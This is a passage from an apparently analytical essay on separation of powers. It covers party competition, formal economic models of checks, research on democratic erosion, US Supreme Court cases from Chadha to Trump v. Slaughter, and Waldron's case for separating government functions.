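Law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes made the best-known case against Madison's premise in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (*Harvard Law Review*, 2006). They argue that Madison never explained what would tie politicians' interests to the power of their branch. Politicians need votes, and voters mostly care about what the government does, not which branch decides it. Political parties formed within a few years of ratification and gave members of different branches a reason to cooperate.

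On this account, the strength of checks depends on elections. Under divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers of Congress, party competition also sets the branches against each other, with a result much like the one Madison expected. Under unified government, the legislators who could obstruct the president are his allies and have little wish to do so. Of the 25 Congresses that began between 1969 and 2017, the president's party lacked control of one or both chambers in 18 and controlled both in seven.

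New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* cites three congressional investigations. The Watergate investigation, the Senate's 1975 inquiry into abuses by the CIA and the FBI, and the hearings on the Iran-Contra affair, in which President Reagan's officials secretly sold arms to Iran, all took place when Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president. A list of famous cases could leave out less publicized ones, but broader studies also support the claim. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, in *Delegating Powers* (1999), found that important laws passed between 1947 and 1992 gave the executive less discretion under divided government. William Howell and Jon Pevehouse found in 2005 that presidents began major military operations less often when the opposing party held more seats in Congress, but they found no such pattern for minor operations.

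The evidence on investigations is less consistent. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew compared the Congresses from 1946 to 1990 and found that divided government made little difference to the number of high-publicity investigations or important laws. In *Investigating the President* (2016), Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler studied 1898 to 2014 and found that the House investigated presidents much more under divided government, especially when the parties were far apart. The pattern in the Senate was weaker. Part of the difference between the two studies may come from Mayhew's period, when each party included both liberals and conservatives.

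Howell, Adler and colleagues also revised Mayhew's finding on laws. Their paper, *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, found that divided government reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30 per cent, had no real effect on laws of middling importance and slightly increased the number of trivial ones. Divided government therefore makes the veto and the second chamber more effective as checks, but they stop good bills as well as bad ones.

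### Judges, second chambers and factions

According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, Levinson and Pildes thought that courts could restrain political majorities only under divided government. One reply is that judges stay in office long after the politicians who chose them. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers when the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs in February 2026, and three of the six justices in the majority were Republican appointees, two of them chosen by Trump. The ruling counts against Levinson and Pildes's claim, but long tenure only delays a party's influence over the courts. Democrats controlled the presidency and Congress from 1933 to 1947, and by the end of 1941 Franklin Roosevelt had appointed seven new justices to the nine-member Court.

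Another reply is that the House and Senate can disagree even when one party runs both, since their members serve different terms and represent different voters. In 2017 the Republican House passed a bill to repeal much of President Obama's health insurance law. A narrower repeal failed 49 to 51 in the Republican Senate because three Republicans voted with the Democrats.

Whether branches check each other can also depend on factions within parties. Gregory Elinson, a legal scholar, studied the impeachments of Clinton and Trump together with efforts to reform immigration, health care and social security. He argues that whether a president threatens Congress's authority depends more on disagreement within parties than on whether control of government is unified or divided. Nor, in his view, do opposition majorities reliably protect that authority, since they have yet to mount a "sustained defense"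 of it. In 1937 Democrats held more than three quarters of the Senate, yet it voted 70 to 20 to send Roosevelt's plan to add justices to the Supreme Court back to committee, where it died. In December 2024, South Korea's opposition parties held 192 seats in the Assembly, eight short of the number needed to impeach President Yoon, so they depended on dissenters in his own party.

Elinson's argument limits the party objection, but much of the objection still holds. Factions are an unreliable check because they restrain a president only when he happens to offend one of them, and they matter less as parties become more uniform.

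If parties do most of the checking, a constitution could give some powers directly to the opposition. Levinson and Pildes proposed oversight rights for the minority party, as NYU Law reported. In Germany, a quarter of the members of parliament can already require a committee of inquiry, even if the governing majority objects. When the two largest parties governed together after 2013, the opposition held only 127 of 631 seats, too few to require one. Parliament temporarily lowered the threshold to 120 members.

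The voting system also affects whether legislators check the executive. In *Political Parties, Voting Systems, and the Separation of Powers*, Stephen Gardbaum argues that parties and voting systems can make branches more or less separate in practice than they are under the constitution. British prime ministers usually lead a party with a majority in the House of Commons, so they rarely lose a vote. Danish prime ministers also answer to parliament, but proportional representation seldom gives one party a majority, so they must usually bargain with other parties to pass a bill.

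### A model of two bodies and one treasury

Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, ask what divided institutions would do for voters if every office-holder were selfish. They treat a constitution as an incomplete contract. It specifies who may decide but cannot specify in advance what they should decide, so officials can use their authority for their own benefit. Voters can punish them only by removing them at the next election. They conclude that separate bodies help prevent abuse only when their interests conflict and policy requires both to agree.

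A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a country earns 100 a year and needs 20 in taxes for schools and roads. Officials can take additional money, called rents, for themselves. Voters set a limit on rents and re-elect officials who respect it. Officials value each year half as much as the year before.

A single ruler can take all 100 and lose office. If he respects a limit of *r* every year, his expected gain is *r* + *r*/2 + *r*/4 and so on, which adds up to 2*r*. He respects the limit only if 2*r* is at least 100, so the lowest limit that works is 50. Voters keep 30 after paying for services. If they tried to keep more, the ruler would do better by taking everything.

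Now suppose two bodies can each draw on the treasury without the other's permission. Each gains 2*r* by respecting its limit. A body that cheats can take everything the other leaves, 100 − *r*. Each therefore respects its limit only if 2*r* is at least 100 − *r*, so the lowest limit that works is 33⅓ each, or about 67 in total. Voters keep only 13. Economists call this a common-pool problem because each body gets all of what it takes but bears only part of the loss.

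In the next arrangement, one body only sets the total tax and the other only spends it. The taxing body gains nothing by setting taxes too high, since the spending body will take the extra money and voters will remove the taxing body from office. It therefore keeps taxes at the level voters accept. The spending body can steal at most 20 + *r*, the money in the budget. It has no reason to steal that much if 2*r* is at least 20 + *r*, so a limit of 20 is enough, and voters keep 60.

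| Arrangement | Officials take | Voters keep after paying for services |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 50 | 30 |
| Two bodies, each spending freely | 67 | 13 |
| One body taxes, the other spends | 20 | 60 |
| One body taxes, the other spends, and they collude | 50 | 30 |

The last row shows the two bodies cooperating against the voters. They can take 100 by taxing everything and sharing it, so voters must again allow them 50 to deter them from doing so. A disciplined party that controls both bodies could do the same, which is the party objection in economic terms. In a companion paper, *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, Persson and colleagues say that separation can harm voters if it creates a common-pool problem, and that the bodies must be unable to collude for it to work.

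The model justifies less blending of powers than it may seem to. When one body taxes and the other spends, neither has a veto, and each does a job the other may not do. Theft still requires both bodies, much as persecution under the pure doctrine requires a legislature, an executive and a court. In the example, separation does harm when each body can act alone on the same treasury. But the better result also depends on someone stopping the taxing body from spending, and under the pure doctrine nobody has that authority. Trump's use of military funds for the border wall shows that this is a practical problem.

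The simplified example assumes that voters can see how much officials take. Persson and colleagues also consider voters who know less than their officials, and find that appropriate checks help voters get information from officials. This is plausible, because a legislature that will lose money to an executive's padded budget has a reason to expose the padding.

Antifederalists objected that sharing a decision lets each branch blame the other. Stephenson and Nzelibe (2010), in *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes*, modelled voters who cannot be sure whether a president is biased. They compared a president who decides alone, one who needs Congress's consent, and one who may choose whether to ask for it. Voters protect themselves against bias by punishing failures more heavily than they reward successes, and they rely less on this crude method when Congress provides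 a check. Requiring consent need not make policy change less likely overall, probably because a president who faces milder punishment is more willing to propose changes. In this model, voters can adjust to shared blame, provided they know which branches took part.

### Why voters sometimes vote to remove checks

Voters approved constitutions that weakened checks on popular presidents in Venezuela in 1999, Ecuador in 2008 and Bolivia in 2009, each time with more than 60 per cent of the vote. Venezuela's new constitution abolished the senate, lengthened the president's term from five years to six and allowed immediate re-election. These results are surprising if checks reduce what officials steal, because voters should then want to keep them.

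Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, explain such votes with a model in which most voters are poor and want the government to redistribute money from the rich. The president cares partly about poor voters and partly about his own rents. The rich minority may be able to organise and bribe politicians. Checks reduce the president's rents, which helps the poor, but they also make him cheaper to bribe.

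In an online appendix, Acemoglu and colleagues show how vetoes produce this result. The president and a single legislator, who both represent the poor, negotiate over taxes, payments to each group and their own rents, one item at a time. Each vetoes the other's rents because he would rather the money went to citizens. Rents fall to zero, and if nobody offers bribes, the poor receive the whole budget. But because the two officials have no rents, a rich lobby can win them over with a modest bribe. Without checks, the president already has the policy he wants, and bribing him to change it would cost more than the rich would gain.

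Suppose the budget is 100 and an unchecked president keeps 20, leaving 80 for the poor. With checks, the poor receive 100 if the rich fail to organise and, in the worst case, nothing if the rich succeed. In that case, the poor do better on average without checks if the rich have more than a 20 per cent chance of succeeding. If the budget is 200 and the president still keeps 20, the threshold falls to 10 per cent because more money is at risk. This fits the paper's prediction that voters are less likely to want checks where inequality and potential taxes are high and the elite is well organised.

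When parliament has more chambers, the rich must bribe more people, which costs more. In the appendix, this makes checks and balances more attractive, but only if every chamber represents the poor. A chamber that represents the rich may further reduce the president's rents and make him even cheaper to bribe.

The paper cites the histories of Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela as support, and an earlier version (2011) also reports evidence from a Latin American survey of voters' attitudes. The model was likely to fit these countries, but other explanations fit them too. Many Venezuelans had lost faith in the established parties before Hugo Chávez was elected in 1998, and may have voted for him without much thought about lobbying. The model also leaves out what happens if voters change their minds. In 2015 Venezuelans gave the opposition two thirds of the seats in the National Assembly, but a supreme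 court loyal to Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, blocked its laws and briefly took over its powers in 2017.

Voters may also accept weaker checks because they want a policy quickly. Forteza and Pereyra (2017) argue that voters do so when they believe that important reforms are at stake, the reforms will probably help them, and the president is committed to the reforms. A president who is too fond of reform, or of rents, has reason to claim that reform is always necessary. Voters who know this will discount the claim, but they may still accept weaker checks if the losses to corruption seem tolerable. Gratton and Morelli (2021) add that voters who want rapid change can see checks as limits on their democratic rights, and that emergencies such as the Covid-19 pandemic increase the demand for decisive action.

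### Whether checks halt democratic erosion

Democracies now decline more often through gradual weakening by elected leaders than through sudden coups. Laebens and Lührmann (2021), in *What halts democratic erosion?*, used expert ratings from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project to select three cases where this kind of decline began but stopped before democracy broke down. The cases were Benin from 2007 to 2012, Ecuador from 2008 to 2010, and South Korea, where the decline ended with the removal of President Park Geun-hye.

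Laebens and Lührmann studied countries where democratic erosion stopped, and found that checks worked only in combination with other pressures. Institutional limits, such as independent courts and presidential term limits, mattered when an economic downturn or a corruption scandal also turned the public against the government. In South Korea, journalists exposed President Park's secret dealings with a friend, and huge crowds demonstrated for weeks. The Assembly then impeached her with 234 votes, including many from her own party, and the Constitutional Court removed her. The study left out countries where erosion continued, so it cannot show how often the same combination failed.

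In *How Democracies Prevail* (2021), Vanessa Boese and colleagues examined a larger sample, covering democracies since 1900. They counted 59 periods of substantial decline since 1993, 36 of which had ended in democratic breakdown. Countries whose courts strongly constrained the executive were less likely to begin a decline and more likely to survive one. Wealth was associated only with avoiding a decline.

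This is an association, and some of the causation may run the other way. Leaders who weaken democracy usually start with the legislature and the courts, move on to the press and civic groups, and interfere with elections last. Weak courts may therefore be an early sign of democratic decline as well as a reason it succeeds. V-Dem's index of electoral democracy excludes the courts' power over the executive, which avoids an obvious circularity, but it still depends on experts' judgement. Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) warn that experts may have become more pessimistic. They found little sign of a worldwide decline in more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections.

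Recovery from democratic decline is also common. Marina Nord and colleagues (2025), in *When Autocratization Is Reversed*, identified 102 cases between 1900 and 2023 in which a decline led to a renewed move towards democracy. About half of all declines reversed in this way, as did 73 per cent of those in the last thirty years. The count includes countries that recovered only after democracy had collapsed, and it does not measure how much checks contributed.

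Hungary and Poland show how much party control matters to these results. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won 53 per cent of the vote in Hungary but 68 per cent of the seats, enough to amend the constitution without any other party. It wrote a new constitution and filled the Constitutional Court with its own choices. Poland's Law and Justice party won a majority in 2015 but never had enough seats to amend the constitution. It took control of the Constitutional Tribunal anyway, because its ally, President Andrzej Duda, refused to swear in judges the previous parliament had elected.

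Law and Justice lost its majority in Poland's parliament in 2023, but President Andrzej Duda, whom the party had backed, stayed in office until August 2025. When the new majority passed bills to restore the independence of the courts, he blocked the main ones by referring them to the Constitutional Tribunal, most of whose members Law and Justice had chosen.

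## American courts between strict separation and mutual checks

Poland's dispute over its courts went before judges, as American disputes about the boundaries between branches usually do. American judges have no general separation-of-powers clause to apply, because the Senate rejected an amendment that would have added one in 1789. They infer the rules from how the Constitution distributes powers. Because the text both divides and blends functions, they have developed two different tests.

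A formalist judge classifies the disputed act as legislative, executive or judicial, then checks whether the right branch performed it by the procedure the Constitution lays down. If not, the arrangement is invalid, however useful. A functionalist judge considers whether an arrangement upsets the balance among the branches, for example by keeping one from doing its main job or by letting another grow at its expense. Despite its name, functionalism tolerates mixed functions more than formalism does. Formalism is closer to strict separation of functions, although formalists accept the veto and the other mixtures that the Constitution itself contains.

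### The legislative veto

Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, came to the United States as a student and stayed after his visa expired in 1972. In 1974 an immigration judge, who worked for the executive branch, suspended his deportation after finding that he had lived in the country for seven years, was of good character and would suffer extreme hardship if he had to leave. The statute that allowed such suspensions also let either chamber of Congress cancel one by its own resolution. In December 1975 the House canceled the suspensions of Chadha and five other people. Members had no printed text of the resolution, held no debate and took no recorded vote. They relied on a subcommittee chairman's statement that the six did not meet the hardship requirement.

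The legislative veto was an active check that let Congress delegate a broad power and still block particular uses of it. According to a count quoted in the Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress had put 295 legislative veto provisions into 196 statutes since 1932.

Chief Justice Warren Burger's majority opinion is a clear example of formalism. He classified the House's resolution as legislative because it changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, including Chadha and the Attorney General. The Constitution allows Congress to do that only if both chambers agree and the President has a chance to veto the result. Burger did not deny that the legislative veto might be useful, but he wrote that convenience and efficiency are not "the primary objectives" of democratic government.

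Justice Lewis Powell agreed that the resolution was invalid, but because he thought the House had done a court's work by deciding whether six named people met a legal standard. Justice Byron White dissented on functionalist grounds. He argued that agencies were already making binding rules without a vote in either chamber, so he saw little reason why Congress could not keep a check on the power it had given them. Burger answered that an agency filling in the details of a statute is executing it, and that courts can hold the agency to the statute's terms.

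Chadha's case is a weak argument for the legislative veto, since the House treated him far more carelessly than the immigration judge had. But Powell's reasoning would have protected him without necessarily ending legislative vetoes over general rules. Burger's reasoning ended them all, including the one Congress had relied on to control emergency powers, and left the delegated powers in place. Congress kept enacting vetoes anyway, and by 2005 Louis Fisher of the Congressional Research Service had counted more than 400 new ones. Courts would not enforce them, but agencies often complied because the committees concerned controlled their budgets.

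### Budget cuts by the wrong branch

In 1985 Congress set annual ceilings on the federal deficit. If the deficit was going to exceed that year's ceiling, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's auditing office, would work out the necessary cuts, and the President would have to order them. Congress could remove the Comptroller General by a joint resolution, for reasons such as inefficiency.

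In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's power to decide federal budget cuts by seven votes to two. Burger reasoned that an officer whom Congress can remove is subservient to Congress, and that deciding on cuts under a statute is executing the law, which Congress may not do. White dissented again. He saw little threat to the balance between Congress and the President, because Congress had never used its removal power since creating the office in 1921 and a joint resolution to remove the officer would have to go to the President.

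Justice John Paul Stevens reached the majority's result by classifying the same cuts as legislative. He thought that many government acts have no fixed character and that a function can, "like a chameleon", take on the colour of the office that performs it. This is a serious difficulty for formalists, who must classify an act before they can say who should perform it.

*Clinton v. New York* (1998) was an easier case for the formalists. The Line Item Veto Act of 1996 let the President sign a bill and then, within five days, cancel individual spending items or certain tax benefits. Clinton cancelled a provision that would have spared New York from repaying disputed federal health funds and another that gave a tax break to some sellers of food-processing plants. Stevens wrote for six justices that the President had in effect amended two statutes, which nothing in the Constitution allows him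 to do. Unlike a veto of the whole bill, cancellation left behind a law that neither chamber had passed, so under Montesquieu's distinction the President was enacting law rather than preventing it.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, saw no danger to the balance of power because Congress had chosen to grant the power, had limited it, and could exempt any future bill from it. The two tests can therefore give different results for the same statute, even when everyone accepts the facts.

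### A prosecutor and a sentencing commission

Functionalism prevailed in two cases decided between *Bowsher* and *Clinton*. A 1978 law dealt with the problem of an administration investigating its own senior officials. If the Attorney General found reasonable grounds to investigate further, he had to ask a special panel of judges to appoint an independent counsel, whom he could dismiss only for good cause. One such counsel, Alexia Morrison, investigated whether Theodore Olson, a former Justice Department official, had misled Congress.

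In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), seven justices upheld the independent counsel law. Chief Justice William Rehnquist accepted that prosecution was an executive function, but asked whether the limits on dismissal interfered with the President's ability to do his constitutional job. He concluded that they did not, because the Attorney General could still remove a counsel for misconduct. Justice Antonin Scalia, the only dissenter, argued that the Constitution gives the President all the executive power and that the law took some of it away. He also warned that a prosecutor appointed to pursue one person, with no other cases to handle, would lack a sense of proportion.

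Both opinions in *Morrison v. Olson* raised valid concerns. Strict separation would have left some of the President's subordinates to decide whether to prosecute others. But Kenneth Starr, the best-known counsel appointed under the independent counsel law, began by investigating an Arkansas land deal and ended by investigating Clinton's testimony about an affair. By 1999, neither party wanted to renew the law.

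*Mistretta v. United States* (1989) concerned a commission that Congress created to write sentencing rules for the federal courts. Congress placed it in the judicial branch and required at least three of its seven voting members to be federal judges, but let the President appoint all seven with the Senate's consent and remove them for cause. John Mistretta, who had pleaded guilty in a cocaine case, argued that judges were making law.

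Eight justices rejected his argument. They said that Congress had given the commission detailed instructions and that judges had long written rules of court procedure, so the arrangement neither weakened the courts nor gave them much new power. Scalia, again the only dissenter, called the commission "a sort of junior-varsity Congress". Its rules changed the legal position of every federal defendant, which made them legislative by Burger's definition in *Chadha*.

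### Two objections to the case law

Formalism has no reliable way to classify the hard cases, and functionalism has no way to measure the balance it protects. The law professor Elizabeth Magill makes a more basic criticism in "The Real Separation in Separation of Powers Law" (*Virginia Law Review*, 2000). She argues that judges and scholars treat the separation of functions and the balance among branches as parts of a single aim, preventing any branch from becoming too strong, but rarely explain how one produces the other. A court that returns a function to its proper branch can leave the branches less evenly matched than before.

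*Chadha* illustrates her point. Burger quoted Madison and Hamilton on the need to restrain the legislature, then applied the lawmaking procedure in a way that left the executive with broad delegated powers and one fewer check on them. In a second article, "Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law" (2001), Magill suggested paying less attention to the three branches and more to how widely authority is spread among the many officials who hold it. This approach has a significant drawback, since it gives judges no obvious rule for deciding when authority is spread widely enough.

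In "The Separation-of-Powers Counterrevolution" (*Yale Law Journal*, 2022), Nikolas Bowie and Daphna Renan argue that judges should not police the boundaries between the branches at all, because the Constitution mostly leaves Congress and the President to settle their relations through legislation. On this view, a statute that both chambers passed and the President signed already contains the elected branches' answer to the constitutional question. A court that strikes it down replaces their answer with its own, and the court is hardly neutral, since it is one of the three branches.

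The Line Item Veto Act is a good test of this argument, because Congress gave away its own power and Clinton signed the bill. Bowie and Renan's view would let that bargain stand. But the two branches may agree to something that suits them both and hurts other people. Members of Congress could vote for popular spending and leave the President to cancel it, making it harder for voters to know whom to blame. A later Congress that regretted the bargain would also face the veto ratchet. These are reasons for some outside check on such agreements, though they do not show that judges will choose the right ones to undo.

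### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Federal Trade Commission combines all three functions. It writes rules against unfair or deceptive business practices, investigates and sues companies, and hears some cases itself. In 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. Congress gave it five commissioners with seven-year terms, allowed no more than three from one party, and let the President dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld this limit on dismissal, reasoning that the commission's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", not executive.

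In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of any of the three faults. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency carrying out a statute against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". This includes the FTC's rules and in-house hearings as well as its lawsuits. The Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so anyone who uses it must answer to him, and Roberts thought officers are accountable to the President only if he can dismiss them at will.

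Roberts also argued that voters know whom to punish if the President controls every executive officer, an argument the Antifederalists would have recognised. He quoted Hamilton's warning that having several people in charge of the executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". In Roberts's view, protecting FTC commissioners from removal did not take the agency out of politics, because it made them less dependent on the President and often more dependent on Congress, which still controlled their budget.

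Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent is functionalist. She pointed out that the Constitution does not mention a presidential power of dismissal, and argued that it therefore leaves Congress and the President to balance accountability against other values, such as stability and impartiality. Her view of the judges' role resembles Bowie and Renan's. The President already had considerable influence over the FTC. He chose its chair, could shape its budget and could dismiss a commissioner for misconduct, and the agency's policies changed from one administration to the next. The limits on dismissing commissioners kept him from having complete control.

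She also explained why the other safeguards depend on protection from removal. Limiting each party to three seats and giving commissioners seven-year terms does little if the President can dismiss everyone from the other party at any time. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two commissioners left, both Republicans. She concluded that the President "emerges with far greater power than ever before", though she conceded that nobody could be certain how the change would turn out.

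### The problem of the second best

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the powers it left with the agencies. He does not accept that everything the FTC does is executive. In his view, Congress had given such agencies large amounts of legislative and judicial power, including the power to judge disputes in-house. He wrote that "now the house is white", because the ruling put those powers under the President's control as well.

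Economists call this kind of difficulty the problem of the second best, after a 1956 paper by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. When the best arrangement depends on several conditions and one of them cannot be met, meeting all the others can make matters worse, because one fault may have been limiting the harm from another. For example, a polluting monopoly overcharges, so it sells less and pollutes less than competing firms would. Breaking it up lowers prices but increases pollution.

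The FTC departed from strict separation by mixing functions and by having independent commissioners. The Court corrected only the commissioners' independence. The table compares who would have to cooperate to write a rule against a company's usual business practice, prosecute the company for breaking it and judge the case.

| | Functions strictly separated | Independent commission | Commission under presidential control |
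|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the rule | Congress | Commissioners | Commissioners whom the President can dismiss |
| Brings the case | The President's officers | Commissioners | The same commissioners |
| Judges it first | A court | Commissioners | The same commissioners |
| Could direct all three steps | Nobody | A majority of the commissioners | The President |

In the last two columns the company can still appeal to a federal court, but both arrangements are far from strict separation, and an independent commission is not obviously safer for a company that the commissioners dislike. The difference between the two is clearer when many agencies are involved. FTC commissioners had no authority over broadcasting licences, stock markets or nuclear power, whereas a President who controls all the commissions can combine their powers. Gorsuch imagined a business that survives an investigation by the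 communications regulator, then faces a new FTC rule against its trade practices, and then a prosecution for a crime that the securities regulator has just created.

He gave a real example of agency pressure. In September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objecting to a late-night host's remarks, said there would be more work for his agency if broadcasters did not act. This shows what an official who shares the President's aims can do with such powers. But it happened nine months before the ruling, so it also shows that an agency's formal independence was no guarantee against such pressure.

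The second-best argument is strongest if Congress would not have granted these powers to the President directly. There is good evidence of this for some agencies. Sotomayor quoted a 1941 history which found that nobody had proposed setting up the FTC without independence. Within weeks of the 1935 decision, the House amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to give its members the same protection. But Congress has also delegated very broad powers to departments whose heads the President could always dismiss, and Gorsuch admitted that Congress might have done the same here.

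Sotomayor observed that if the FTC had acquired too much power since 1935, the Court could have taken away the added powers and kept the commissioners' protection from removal. Roberts left the question of which option Congress would have preferred for a later case that raised it. In a footnote, he wrote that the remedy for an executive branch Congress never imagined was not "a headless fourth branch that the Framers never dreamed of".

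*Chadha* had the same weakness as *Slaughter*, since in both cases the Court removed a limit on delegated power but kept the delegation. *Clinton* avoided this weakness because the Court struck down the delegation itself, which returned the power to Congress. A ruling for strict separation can therefore concentrate power or disperse it, depending on whether the Court removes a restraint on the President's power or a source of it.

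Gorsuch would remove the remaining mixtures of powers too, by forbidding Congress to delegate lawmaking and sending more agency cases to judges and juries. The Court has made some progress on the second. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it held that the securities regulator must go before a jury to seek fines for fraud. The first looks much less likely. The Court has not struck down a federal statute for delegating legislative power since 1935, and in 2025 it rejected such a challenge to a telephone subsidy programme by six votes to three, with Gorsuch in dissent. Until a majority changes its mind, the President will hold the combined powers.

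Congress could act instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several possibilities, including taking back some of the powers Congress has delegated. Congress could also require a minimum number of commissioners before an agency may act, or a majority large enough to need at least one minority-party vote. A President who dismissed the opposition's commissioners could not use the agency until the Senate confirmed replacements. This would check a President who wants to use an agency against someone, but not one who wants it to do nothing. Congress might also have to override a veto to pass any such law.

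### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, differently. Its governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud. A lower court ordered that she stay in office while she sued, and *Trump v. Cook* (2026) left that order in place by five votes to four. Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that Trump had not given Cook the notice and chance to respond that the statute required.

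That conclusion would have helped Cook little if the President had a constitutional right to dismiss her at will, so Roberts also held that her protection from removal was valid. He wrote that the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered by Congress in 1791 and 1816, which were largely free of presidential control because the founders feared political manipulation of the currency. Justice Clarence Thomas rejected the exception and maintained that the President may remove executive officers at will (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The other three dissenters objected mainly to how the majority had handled the case at this early stage.

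Roberts draws a rule from history that sounds formalist, but his reasons for protecting the Federal Reserve are about consequences. He wrote that even the appearance of independence matters to its work, and that the Court did not want to cast doubt on one of the world's most important financial institutions. Sotomayor joined his opinion in *Cook* and asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the same reasoning should stop at monetary policy, when Congress had also wanted to keep nuclear safety and consumer protection at a distance from politics. Besides setting interest rates, the Federal Reserve regulates banks and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks very much like the work that made the FTC executive. The Court has not said how much more of that work Congress could give the Federal Reserve before its governors lost their protection.

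## Whether functional purity or mutual checking is the deeper ideal

Formalist and functionalist judges disagree about what to protect when the text of the Constitution does not settle a case. Political philosophers have taken up the underlying question of whether functional purity or mutual checking is the deeper ideal.

"Deeper" can mean three things here. Purity would be deeper in justification if the only good reason to want checks were that they protect the separation of functions. It would be deeper in meaning if defining a check required first saying which functions belong to which branch. It would be deeper in maintenance if checks lasted only where functions stayed separate. The same claims can be made in reverse for checking, and each ideal could be deeper in a different sense. For example, separation might last only where there are checks, even if the only reason to want checks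 is to protect separation.

### The case for functional purity

Waldron holds that separating functions has value even if it does not limit or balance power. He finds surprisingly little support for this in the classic authors. Montesquieu, for example, wrote that a judge who was also the legislator would have arbitrary power over citizens, but the reason he gave, that the judge would be the legislator, only restates the premise.

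The main exception is John Locke, who argued in 1690 that legislators make fairer laws when they must live under those laws themselves. The safeguard fails if they also control enforcement, because they can then steer prosecutions away from themselves and their friends. This is an argument for separating functions in particular, since a rival body with a veto would not make legislators live under their own laws. But Waldron admits that a fanatic may accept the burden, and that a law can single out a race or sex to which most legislators do not belong. Legislators can also write themselves an exemption, as the US Congress did until 1995 for many of the workplace laws it imposed on private employers.

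Waldron's own argument concerns the person subject to power. The English jurist A. V. Dicey told how a nobleman's servants thrashed Voltaire in front of their master, and how Voltaire went to the Bastille for complaining. Waldron says that even a deserved thrashing should have come only after a much longer process. A legislature should first have forbidden whatever Voltaire did, early enough for people to know about it. A court should then have heard his side, and an official should have decided when and how to carry out the sentence, leaving time for an appeal. Waldron calls this "articulated" governance and divides it into ten steps, from the first proposal of a policy to the enforcement of a court's order. The steps give people notice, so they can plan their lives, and several chances to object.

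Each function of government has its own standards. A legislature should debate what rule ought to apply to everyone, without considering any particular person. A court should give both sides a formal hearing, and an executive should plan and act decisively. Waldron thinks that mixing the functions corrupts these standards. One of his examples is Soviet "telephone justice", in which powerful officials rang judges to tell them how to decide. Another is *Liversidge v Anderson* (1942), in which Britain's highest court refused to ask whether the Home Secretary had reasonable grounds for detaining a man without trial. Lord Atkin, dissenting, accused his colleagues of being "more executive minded than the executive".

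One difficulty for the claim about standards is that no institution does only one kind of work. Kavanagh points out that legislators deliberately use vague terms such as "reasonable care" and leave courts to work out what they require, so legislators have to think about judging while they legislate. Waldron can accept this, because his principle applies to stages of government more than to branches. He wants an agency that writes rules to do so through a different process, and perhaps with different staff, from the ones it uses to enforce the rules and decide cases. Unlike Gorsuch, he does not object to Congress delegating the rule-making.

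American law already requires some separation of functions within agencies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency employee who prosecutes a case may not help to decide it, but the ban does not apply to agency heads, such as the members of the Federal Trade Commission. Roussin (2017), in *An Obsolete Separation of Powers?*, complains that Waldron relies on old principles that political parties and overlapping functions have overtaken, and that he proposes no new institutions to carry them out. Waldron's remarks on agencies answer part of the complaint, though he concedes that the principle may be obsolete. He can defend only purity of process, which is much weaker than Vile's pure doctrine.

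Separating lawmaking, adjudication and enforcement protects people from arbitrary power, but much less from unjust laws. In the American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, Congress set a general rule, which commissioners applied in individual hearings and marshals enforced. Waldron could object that these were not real hearings, because the accused could not testify and the commissioner earned ten dollars for sending them to the claimant but only five for refusing. But even a fair hearing under the act would have returned people to slavery.

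If one person can go through the stages of governing properly, it is not obvious why different people should run them. Waldron's own examples raise this objection. In Northern Ireland from 1973, judges in "Diplock courts" tried terrorist offences without juries. Such a judge did the jury's work as well as his own, but kept the two apart by formally instructing himself on the law, then finding the facts, and only then passing sentence. Waldron also observes that Thomas Hobbes, who opposed any division of the sovereign's power, still wanted the sovereign to publish laws before punishing anyone and to set up courts.

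Waldron answers that a single ruler will find it hard to keep the stages apart. Even Hobbes confused them when he argued that a sovereign need not obey the law because he can repeal any law that troubles him. This is a good answer, but it recommends separate institutions only as a safeguard for separate stages, much as Madison recommended vetoes as a safeguard for separate departments. The Diplock courts also had safeguards beyond the judges' self-discipline, since judges had to give written reasons for a conviction and the defendant could appeal without permission.

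The evidence that mixing government functions corrupts them is also uneven. Waldron's best examples concern courts that gave way to the executive. He finds it harder to think of cases in which another branch spoiled the executive's work, and relies mainly on generals' complaints about judges who interfere in war. Until 2009 Britain's most senior judges sat in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, and could speak in its debates. Kavanagh reports that defenders usually argued that the judges brought legal knowledge to lawmaking and that convention kept them independent in court. Critics mostly objected to how the arrangement looked.

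### The case for mutual checking

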